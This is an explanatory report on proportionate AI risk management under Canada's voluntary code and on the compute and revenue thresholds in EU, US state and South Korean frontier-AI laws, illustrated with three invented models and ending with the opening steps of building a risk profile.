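# Proportionate risk management for developers of advanced generative AI

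## What proportionate risk management means and where the requirement comes from

Proportionate risk management means matching the effort an organisation spends on preventing harm to the harm its activities could cause. Within artificial intelligence, it matters most to developers of advanced generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request and have a very wide range of uses. In September 2023, Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop or manage advanced generative AI systems (the Canadian Code). Its first measure is a "comprehensive risk management framework proportionate to the nature and risk profile of activities" (ISED, 2023). The Code does not define "risk profile" or "proportionate", so a developer who wants to comply has to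 start with what these terms mean in risk management generally.

### Risk, risk profiles and frameworks

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and gives a wrong answer in one of every hundred, and each wrong answer costs somebody $10. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × $10, or $100,000 a year. Now suppose another model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is the same, yet few people would manage the two risks alike. The developer can learn of the chatbot's errors from complaints within weeks and correct them. The disaster may come without warning, and money may not repair the damage. A careful assessor therefore records probability and severity separately and notes how much confidence each number deserves,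 because the probability of a new kind of harm is often little better than a guess.

A risk profile is a structured account of all the important harms a model could cause, how likely and severe each one is, and what in the model, its release and its use drives it. A risk management framework is an organisation's written processes and responsibilities for finding, assessing, reducing and monitoring those risks.

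ISED says a framework includes policies, procedures and training, so that staff know their duties and the organisation's practices. A working framework also needs someone with the authority to stop a release, a rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a way to get news of an incident to someone who can act on it. Staff need to know when to repeat an assessment because the model or its use has changed. The Canadian Code includes parts of this as separate measures, such as an assessment of foreseeable harms and a database of incidents, but it has no rule on acceptable risk.

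### Why generative models strain the method

Risk assessment usually starts from a product's purpose. An engineer assessing a lift, for example, knows what it will be used for and roughly how many people it will carry. The developer of a generative model has no single purpose to start from. According to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2026, one foundation model (a general model on which others build applications) can serve thousands of tasks, including translation, legal analysis and medical triage. The same mistake about a drug dose is far more dangerous in triage than in a translation exercise.

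ISED attributed the "distinctly broad risk profile" of these systems to the breadth of their training data, their range of potential uses and the scale of their deployment. The harms it described include biased output, loss of privacy and the imitation of real people's voices, which can support deception on a scale that damages courts and democratic institutions. Some users cause harm deliberately, and once another business has built a model into a product, the developer may never see how people use it. However, ISED noted that a product adapted from a general model, such as a customer service tool or an internal knowledge system, generally presents a narrower range of risks than the model itself.

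Three invented models illustrate how far profiles can differ:

- Model A has 70 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. A small firm with 30 million euros in annual revenue sells it to businesses for internal document work.
- Model B has 400 billion parameters and the same amount of training text. It is a public chatbot, and the firm behind it has 300 million dollars in revenue.
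- Model C has 2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. It runs as an agent, which means that it carries out long tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. Its developer has 20 billion dollars in revenue.

The obvious worries with Model A are leaked documents and wrong summaries. Anyone can use Model B, including children and fraudsters. Model C can act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

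### Three meanings of "proportionate"

A rule can make risk management proportionate to the risk, the firm's size or the firm's role. These three approaches often lead to different requirements.

Proportionality to risk means that developers should do more work when harm is more probable or more severe. Model C's developer tests its model longer and guards it more closely than Model A's developer does because more could go wrong with Model C, regardless of either developer's revenue.

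Proportionality to size means lighter duties for smaller firms, and the argument for it is that fixed costs take a larger share of their revenue. If an outside audit costs 300,000 in either currency, it takes 1 percent of the annual revenue of Model A's developer and 0.0015 percent of the revenue of Model C's. Duties designed for the larger firm could drive the smaller one out of the market without making anybody safer. But a fraud victim loses the same amount of money whether the chatbot's developer employs twenty people or twenty thousand. Both arguments are sound, and they are compatible as long as size affects only the form of the work, such as the number of staff and the length of the documents, and small firms are held to the same acceptable level of risk as large ones.

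Proportionality to role means that each organisation handles the risks it can control. The Canadian Code distinguishes developers from managers, the organisations that run a system's operations. According to the law firm MLT Aikins's summary in *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, developing covers choosing methods, collecting and processing data, and building and testing the model. Managing covers controlling how the system operates and who has access to it, and monitoring its use. One company can be both a developer and a manager.

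ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* illustrates why the split matters with the example of a system that gives somebody inaccurate health advice. The manager, who monitors for such incidents, may be able to adjust its own safeguards in response. If the fault needs the developer's attention, the manager reports it, and the developer logs the report and updates the system as needed. Without that report, a developer who can't see the conversations might never learn of the error, which a manager without access to the model's training could hardly repair alone.

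Official descriptions of the Canadian duty measure proportion differently. The Code's phrase "the nature and risk profile of activities" points to risk. The Government of Canada's launch announcement, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), instead describes the framework as proportionate to "the scale and impact of their activities". Impact is close to severity, but scale is ambiguous. It could mean the number of people a system reaches, which affects risk, or the size of the business, which by itself does not. According to the OECD policy database entry *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026), ISED's later implementation guide for managers recommends tailoring the approach to an organisation's risk profile and operational context.

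Signatories commit to the wording of the Code, and the best reading of that wording is that their obligations are proportionate to risk. The Code accounts for role by listing separate measures for developers and managers. It does not account for size, and it has no exemption or lighter list for small firms. A small developer can still argue that its activities are modest, but it has to base that argument on what its model does and who uses it.

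### What the Canadian Code contains

The Code applies to generative systems with general-purpose capabilities, which people can adapt to many uses, including some the developer did not train them for. ISED's examples are ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard (Google's chatbot, since renamed Gemini) and Llama, a family of models from Meta. The Code excludes generative tools for specific, low-risk functions, such as grammar correction. A tool must be both specific and low-risk to be excluded, so the maker of a tool that drafts diagnoses could not rely on the exclusion. Model A does one kind of work for its customers but is still a general-purpose model underneath, so the Code covers it, though its risks are narrower. ISED mentions corporate knowledge management as a use with narrower risks and adds that developers and managers must still identify and mitigate them.

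Signatories commit to work towards six outcomes:

- Accountability: organisations understand their role, have suitable risk management systems and share information with one another.
- Safety: they assess risks and put mitigations in place before deployment.
- Fairness and equity: they assess and address effects on fairness throughout development and deployment.
- Transparency: they publish enough for consumers to make informed decisions and for experts to judge whether the organisation has dealt with the risks.
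- Human oversight and monitoring: they watch how people use the system after deployment and update it when risks materialise.
- Validity and robustness: the system works as intended, resists cyber attacks and behaves in ways its developer understands.

ISED lists 18 measures under these outcomes and assigns each one by role and by whether the system is available for public use. In the condensed version below, "all" means the measure applies to both public and non-public systems.

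| Outcome | Measure | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Proportionate risk management framework | All | All |
| Accountability | Sharing of information and best practices on risk management | All | All |
| Accountability | Multiple lines of defence, including third-party audits before release | Public only | None |
| Safety | Assessment of reasonably foreseeable harms, including misuse | All | All |
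| Safety | Proportionate measures to reduce risks of harm | All | None |
| Safety | Guidance on appropriate use for downstream firms | All | None |
| Fairness and equity | Assessment and curation of training data | All | None |
| Fairness and equity | Testing for biased output before release | All | None |
| Transparency | Published information on capabilities and limitations | Public only | None |
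| Transparency | Free and reliable method for detecting the system's output, such as a watermark | Public only | None |
| Transparency | Published description of training data types and of risk measures | Public only | None |
| Transparency | Clear labelling of systems that people could mistake for humans | None | All |
| Oversight and monitoring | Monitoring for harmful uses or impacts | None | All |
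| Oversight and monitoring | Database of reported incidents, with updates as needed | All | None |
| Validity and robustness | Varied testing before deployment | All | None |
| Validity and robustness | Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail | All | None |
| Validity and robustness | Cyber-security assessment and proportionate protection | All | Public only |
| Validity and robustness | Benchmarking against recognised standards | All | None |

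The developer of a non-public system takes on 12 measures and its manager takes on 5. For a public system, the developer takes on 16 and the manager 6. Only three measures apply in every case: a risk management framework, information sharing and an assessment of foreseeable harms.

Public release adds four measures for developers. Three give outsiders information about the system's abilities and limits, its training data, and which content it generated. The fourth is multiple lines of defence, including third-party audits. For managers, public release adds one measure, a cyber-security assessment. ISED lists more measures for public systems because, it says, wide availability exposes them to a wider range of harmful or inappropriate use.

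The table gives mixed results for the invented models. Twelve measures apply to Model A's developer, and 5 apply to a business that runs Model A for its staff. The firm behind Model B develops and manages a public system, so all 18 apply to it. The same 18 apply to Model C's developer if it runs the agent itself and opens it to the public, although its model is five times as large by parameter count and can act without supervision. If it sells the agent only to large companies and still runs it for them, 14 measures apply, and the third-party audit is no longer one of them. Yet an agent with access to the internal systems of a few hundred companies could easily be more dangerous than a chatbot open to everyone. Public availability is convenient for sorting systems because it is easy to observe, but it measures only one driver of risk.

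Any distinction between Model B and Model C has to come from the word "proportionate". It appears three times in the 18 measures, applied to the framework, the reduction of harm and cyber-security.

### What the Code leaves undefined

ISED gives no method for measuring a risk profile. The Code has no scale for probability or severity, no list of capabilities that should cause alarm and no threshold above which a model is too risky to release. Two developers could assess the same model, reach opposite conclusions about how much protection it needs, and both claim to comply. According to the OECD entry, the guide for managers refers readers to standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the guide addresses organisations that run systems, and the developers who build them must make the harder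 measurements.

It is also unclear how "comprehensive" and "proportionate" fit together, since a firm could cite either word against the other. The most workable reading is that a framework should be comprehensive in the harms it covers and proportionate in the effort it requires for each. Model A's developer would still ask whether its model could help someone write malicious software, but it might find the answer with a short test, while Model C's developer would need months of work.

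Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fit the scheme badly. Llama, one of ISED's examples, is such a model. The incident procedure depends on a manager reporting problems to the developer, but a developer that has published its weights may not know who is running the model and cannot force an update on copies others already hold.

The Code also contains no penalties, names no regulator to check compliance, and does not require signatories to send their frameworks to anyone. MLT Aikins notes that the Code neither creates new legal obligations nor changes existing ones, so duties under Canada's private-sector privacy law continue as before. The firm still sees some commercial force in the Code. Buyers comparing technology vendors can check whether they have signed, and can use the Code as a yardstick for those that have not, but this creates pressure only if customers ask.

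### From temporary bridge to standing policy

The Code's gaps are easier to understand given how long it was meant to last. In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have regulated AI in the private sector, with a focus on "high-impact" systems. The House of Commons adopted the bill at second reading in April 2023 and sent it to committee. By then ChatGPT and its competitors had spread widely, and ISED did not expect AIDA to become law before 2024.

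ISED consulted on a voluntary code from early August to mid-September 2023 and heard from 92 respondents, including businesses, academics and civil society groups. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the code in Montréal on 27 September. His department described it as a "critical bridge" to the coming law and expected regulations under AIDA to deal with similar issues after further consultation. Because the code was a stopgap, it could leave the method of measurement to those regulations.

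They never came, because Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 federal election. Reviving AIDA would have required a new bill, and the government has chosen not to introduce one. Its national AI strategy of 4 June 2026 contains no general AI statute. The law firm Fasken, in *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), interprets this as "no near-term return to AIDA" and expects obligations to arrive piecemeal, through privacy law, online safety law, standards, certification and government purchasing. Lawyers at Miller Thomson, writing on Mondaq in 2026, also conclude that a comprehensive law is not in prospect for now.

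Canada has therefore not replaced the Code. In early December 2026, the government's AI page, ISED's *Why artificial intelligence matters*, still listed the Code among the country's responsible AI measures, as one that organisations "are encouraged to apply".

As of June 2026, ISED lists 46 signatories. They include Cohere, the Toronto developer of language models for businesses and governments, as well as IBM, Salesforce, BlackBerry and the telecommunications company TELUS. Many of the others mainly use AI or support the industry, including a bank (CIBC), Quebec's regulator of real estate brokers and several research institutes. OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, which developed ISED's own four examples, are not on the list, and neither is Anthropic. The developers of most of the world's strongest models have therefore not made even the voluntary Canadian commitment to a proportionate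 framework.

Two bills before Parliament would impose legal requirements in part of the area the Code covers. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the private-sector privacy law. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*, 2026), is closer to the Code's subject. It would regulate social media and certain AI chatbot services, and Fasken lists duties on harmful chatbot behaviour, crisis intervention, digital safety plans and record-keeping. McLauchlan (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, reported that a new regulator could issue binding orders and fines of up to 10 million dollars or 3 percent of global revenue.

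Neither bill was law in early December 2026. The law professor Michael Geist writes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the House heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings on C-34, starting in mid-November. He objects that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to later regulations. Just after the responsible minister defended the bill before the committee, Howard Law wrote in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) that it was ready for changes. The bill is aimed at services like Model B. If it passes, it would probably change little for Model A, which businesses use for internal documents.

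On 9 November 2026 the Canadian government added another voluntary commitment by joining five other countries and ten companies, including Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. Scott (2026) pointed out in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is unclear how anyone will enforce this. The national strategy also promises a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and 50 million dollars for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models. Either could eventually provide some of the outside checking that the Code lacks.

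### Similar requirements elsewhere

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to such models. Some US states, starting with California, require large developers of frontier models to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Several leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also adopted their own safety frameworks, which require stronger safeguards when dangerous capabilities appear.

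## Deciding which developers and models are covered

The EU and US laws reserve their strictest duties for certain models and developers, so somebody has to identify them before anyone has measured the risk. A thorough assessment can take months, and requiring one from every developer just to find out who needed one would make little sense. Legislators instead sort developers by facts that are easy to establish. Such a simple test will burden some harmless developers and miss some dangerous ones, and moving the threshold to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

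Current laws and codes use five signals:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer can work it out before training begins.
- Revenue appears in a company's accounts. It indicates what the company can afford, and only loosely what its models can do.
- The number of users indicates how many people a fault could reach, but nobody knows it until after release.
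- Public availability is the signal that the Canadian Code uses to assign extra measures. The developer chooses it and can change it later.
- Designation means that a regulator names a particular model after looking at evidence about it. This takes longer, but it can correct mistakes that the other signals make.

### Estimating training compute

For a language model of the usual design, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs on each parameter for each token. It uses two to multiply the parameter by a number and add the result to a running total, then about four more to work backwards through the model and find how the parameter contributed to the error.

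| Model | Calculation | Training compute | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (internal document work) | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 30 million euros |
| B (public chatbot) | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 300 million dollars |
| C (agent) | 6 × 2 trillion × 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 billion dollars |

The formula assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and their developers should count only the parameters in that part. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses a tenth of them for each token would need about a tenth of Model C's compute, which is less than Model B's.

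### Current thresholds

| Regime | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | Provider can rebut it; Commission can designate models below it; no revenue test | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California (SB 53) | More than 10^26 operations | Full duties only if revenue exceeds 500 million dollars | In force since January 2026 |
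| New York (RAISE Act) | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test; exemption for academic research | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois (SB 315) | More than 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | At least 10^26 FLOP | A draft notice adds risk-based criteria | In force since 22 January 2026 |
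| Canadian Code | None | General-purpose capabilities; more measures for public systems | Voluntary |

The EU also has a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model trained with more compute than this normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or images or video from text. All three invented models are well above that level. Their providers, meaning the firms that put them on the EU market under their own names, have documentation and copyright duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and the provider must also manage systemic risk.

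A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Model B's developer would know from its training plan that the model would pass this threshold, which would happen 28 percent of the way through the run. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model lacks such capabilities or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so making a weak argument does not delay them.

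Model B's developer has a reasonable case that its model is not among the most advanced. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counts a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold almost three times Model B's compute. That gap is some evidence for the developer's claim, but the developer would still need test results to make the argument convincing, and two weeks into the notice period it may not have a finished model to test.

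The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the evidence to weigh, including model size, benchmark results and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Model A could reach that number if it sold well, but reach is only one criterion. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

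California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets developers' duties by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. Only large frontier developers have to publish and follow a risk framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

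New York's RAISE Act originally set different thresholds from California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and exempts academic research at New York's accredited colleges and universities.

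Illinois followed in July 2026, and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats both numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in those states as well as nationwide. Crowell & Moring adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models users there can access, so Model C's developer could not avoid them by moving its headquarters.

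South Korea's threshold for "high-performance AI" is 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A draft government notice would combine this threshold with risk-based criteria, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. That could narrow the group of covered systems further. Revenue is not part of the threshold, but Korea uses it, along with user numbers, to decide which foreign providers must appoint a local representative. Under the draft decree described in Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, a foreign provider would need a representative if it had an average of one million daily users in Korea over three months, total revenue of 1 trillion won (about 750 million dollars), or revenue of 10 billion won from AI services.

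### How the regimes sort the three models

| Model | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | General-purpose model, no presumption of systemic risk | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| B | Presumed systemic risk | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| C | Presumed systemic risk | Full duties, once each law applies | Meets the compute threshold |

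The EU presumes that Model B poses systemic risk, while the US states and South Korea do not cover it. Model B falls outside SB 53 because its compute is about a third of the threshold, and it would stay outside even if its developer's modest revenue tripled to 900 million dollars.

Revenue would matter if the same firm trained Model C. With sales of 300 million dollars, it would be a frontier developer in California but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a framework, even though its agent would be as capable as its richest competitor's. An earlier draft of the bill would have counted the firm as large. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from 100 million to 500 million dollars in response to opposition. They also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage.

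Using the previous year's revenue also creates a delay. A firm whose sales rise from 300 million dollars in 2026 to 2 billion in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. AI companies can grow that fast, and their models are no safer during the delay.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and changes by other firms

After the first training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU threshold is also cumulative, and recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

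These additions can push a model over a threshold. Model A is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the EU threshold, a gap equal to 59 percent of its original training compute. Reinforcement learning uses about two operations per parameter for each token the model generates, and six more if the developer then trains on that token. At eight operations per parameter, Model A would reach the threshold after generating and training on about 6.6 trillion tokens. That is a very large programme for a firm with 30 million euros in revenue. Model B would have to add 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice its original training compute, to reach the American threshold. A developer near any threshold should keep a running total of the compute it uses, because its estimate from before the first run will go out of date.

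When another firm modifies a model, the rules must also determine who is responsible for the result. In the EU, the modifying firm becomes a provider itself only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines require the modification to use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Model B, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer that trained Model B on a billion tokens of its own documents would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold.

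Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If that model has systemic risk, they then use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the limit, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For someone modifying Model C, this lowers the limit from 8 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 24. Larger customers therefore benefit when a developer publishes its training compute.

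The one-third rule keeps ordinary customers out of the regime, but because it measures only the size of a change, it can miss small changes that are dangerous. For example, a short round of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still rely on the underlying test of a significant change in systemic risk.

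SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". Read naturally, this excludes a firm that only lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model, because the firm did not perform the original training run. The Illinois bill omits those words and refers only to training a frontier model using enough computing power, so it is less clear whether such a firm is excluded.

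### Does compute track risk?

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple coverage is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are sensible criteria for any coverage test.

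Compute does well on the first two. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before it starts training, and estimating compute from them takes one multiplication. This matters most to small firms. Model A's developer can establish in minutes that the model is below 10^25 FLOP, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities just to prove that it was outside the regime would be expensive. Compute does less well on the third, because outsiders can reproduce the estimate only if the developer publishes the inputs. Otherwise, a regulator needs access to training records.

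Another reason to base coverage on training compute is that more of it generally produces a more capable model, given the same methods and similar data. The largest training runs are therefore a reasonable place to look for dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. The objections concern what happens when methods change.

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Suppose that better methods cut it by two-thirds each year. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then a model with less compute than Model A would have the ability, and no compute threshold for dangerous models would cover that model.

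As developers spend more on training, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With that many models above it, the threshold would no longer single out the few most advanced.

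Given these trends, a single compute threshold cannot for long serve both to watch the frontier, where new dangers appear first, and to control a particular ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon. The threshold should rise as training runs grow if the purpose is to watch the frontier, but fall as the ability requires less compute if the purpose is to control it. The EU's legal test compares models with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the threshold. California's legislature also aimed at the frontier, but it acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

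The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it, but revision has been slow. Its research arm published six reports in October 2025 on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). Reviewing the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Developers plan training runs long in advance, so predictability is a fair reason for caution, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a number from 2023 indefinitely.

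Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and the small model acquires some of the larger one's abilities at much lower cost. Suppose a firm trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text written by Model C. The training takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, far below every threshold for dangerous models. If the compute used to generate the text also counts, as recital 111 suggests, it adds about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold by itself. But a firm that needed only a tenth as much synthetic text would stay below that threshold.

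The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models with a compute cost above 5 million dollars, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, which notes that California has no such clause. The amending bill does not have one either. This was a loss, because distilled models are the kind of small model that a compute threshold misses.

Another gap is that no regime in the table counts the compute used to run a model towards its coverage. Many models now improve their answers by writing out long chains of reasoning first, and agents such as Model C can work on a problem for hours. If Model B writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the extra compute is about 8 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the EU threshold, but it can be enough for the model to complete a hard task it would otherwise fail. A rule that counted this compute would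 be hard to apply, because the amount depends on what each user asks for and is willing to pay.

An alternative is a capability-based trigger, which applies duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. This is closer to the actual concern, and it would catch distilled models and, if testers allow enough time, models that reason at length. But the tests are expensive and come late in development, and a poor test can miss an ability that a determined user would find. Somebody also has to decide which models to test, which again requires an indicator that is inexpensive to measure.

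Compute thresholds and capability tests work better together. A regulator can use compute to determine which developers must test their models, then use the test results to determine what safeguards each developer needs. It can then designate exceptions individually, such as a small model that performs unexpectedly well. The EU's rules are formally similar. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission of a model with high-impact capabilities even if the model is below the compute threshold. But a provider that has not tested its model thoroughly may not know about these capabilities, so the Commission could learn of an exception late.

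### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some critics of compute thresholds would rather decide coverage by company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed triggers such as a developer's total spending on AI research and development.

Much of what determines risk is decided at the company level. Managers decide who can copy a model's parameters, how staff use unreleased models and who is told about an incident. A company can also spread its work over ten models that each stay below a threshold, although all of them share the same knowledge and security weaknesses. Company budgets, which accountants have long experience of checking, include spending on running models and on new training methods, even when it adds little to any one model's training compute.

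Company-based rules can miss small companies that build dangerous models. A firm of twenty people that distils a capable model and publishes its parameters would fall below a spending threshold as easily as a compute threshold, and there will be more such firms if capable models keep getting cheaper to build. Defenders of company-based rules can answer that the largest developers will usually reach a new danger first, so the rules would at least give governments some warning. That is a good argument for starting with large companies, but it does not help once smaller firms can build equally dangerous models.

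A company test can also cover too many companies. A supermarket chain with 20 billion dollars in revenue and a chatbot for recipes does not need a plan for catastrophic risk. Counting only AI spending would solve most of this problem, although firms would then argue about which spending counts. A company test also doesn't identify which of a covered developer's models need attention. Model C's developer probably also has a small translation model, and giving it the same scrutiny as Model C would be disproportionate.

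For these reasons, the practical choice is mainly how to combine the two tests. SB 53 requires both a frontier model and high revenue before the full duties apply, and revenue is a poor choice for the second condition. A new laboratory might have raised billions from investors and spend 2 billion dollars a year on training, but have sales of 50 million. Unless a larger company controls it, California would not treat it as a large frontier developer, even if its model were stronger than Model C. New York's original act would have covered it in full, because that act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than 100 million dollars in total on compute for such models. Compute spending is a better sign than revenue of what a laboratory can build, and a firm that spends this much can also afford to write a framework.

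California can still change which developers it covers, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The department's instructions describe a large frontier developer as "well-resourced". A laboratory with billions in the bank and few customers fits that description, but the revenue test doesn't cover it.

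## Building a risk profile for a generative model

Once a developer knows that it must assess a model, it needs a procedure. The most detailed official one is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (the EU Code), which appeared in July 2025. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 2 deals with identifying risks and Commitment 3 with analysing them. Together they produce this sequence:

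1. List the harms the model could cause.
2. Write scenarios in which each harm happens.
3. Gather information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents.
4. Test the model.
5. Trace the path from the model's abilities to the harm.
6. Estimate the harm's probability and severity.
7. Monitor the model after release and revise the estimates.

The steps overlap, and a surprising test result can lead a developer to revisit the list of harms. The EU Code also says that the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, so it sets no fixed number of scenarios. Model A's developer has no duty to follow the procedure but could work through a short version in a few weeks. Testing alone could take longer than that for Model C.

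### Listing the harms

Signatories of the EU Code must always analyse four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyber attacks; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They keep a risk on their list only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. They also consider whether the harm would happen quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause it.

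The Generative AI Profile that accompanies NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a broader alternative. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote it for organisations of any size that build or use generative AI, and it describes 12 risks.

| Harm | EU Code | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Always | Yes |
| Cyber attacks | Always | Yes |
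| Loss of control | Always | No |
| Manipulation | Always, if large in scale or aimed at powerful people | Partly, through disinformation and emotional dependence |
| Bias, loss of privacy, environmental damage, abusive content | Only if systemic | Yes |
| Concentration of power | Only if systemic | No |
| False answers stated with confidence | Only as a source of other risks | Yes |
| Copyright infringement and exposed trade secrets | No | Yes |
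| Untraceable or poorly checked components from suppliers | No | Yes |

The EU list suits Model C better than Model A. If Model A reveals a payroll file to the wrong employee, the harm to the customer is serious but not systemic. A developer that assessed only the four compulsory risks would miss Model A's most likely harm.

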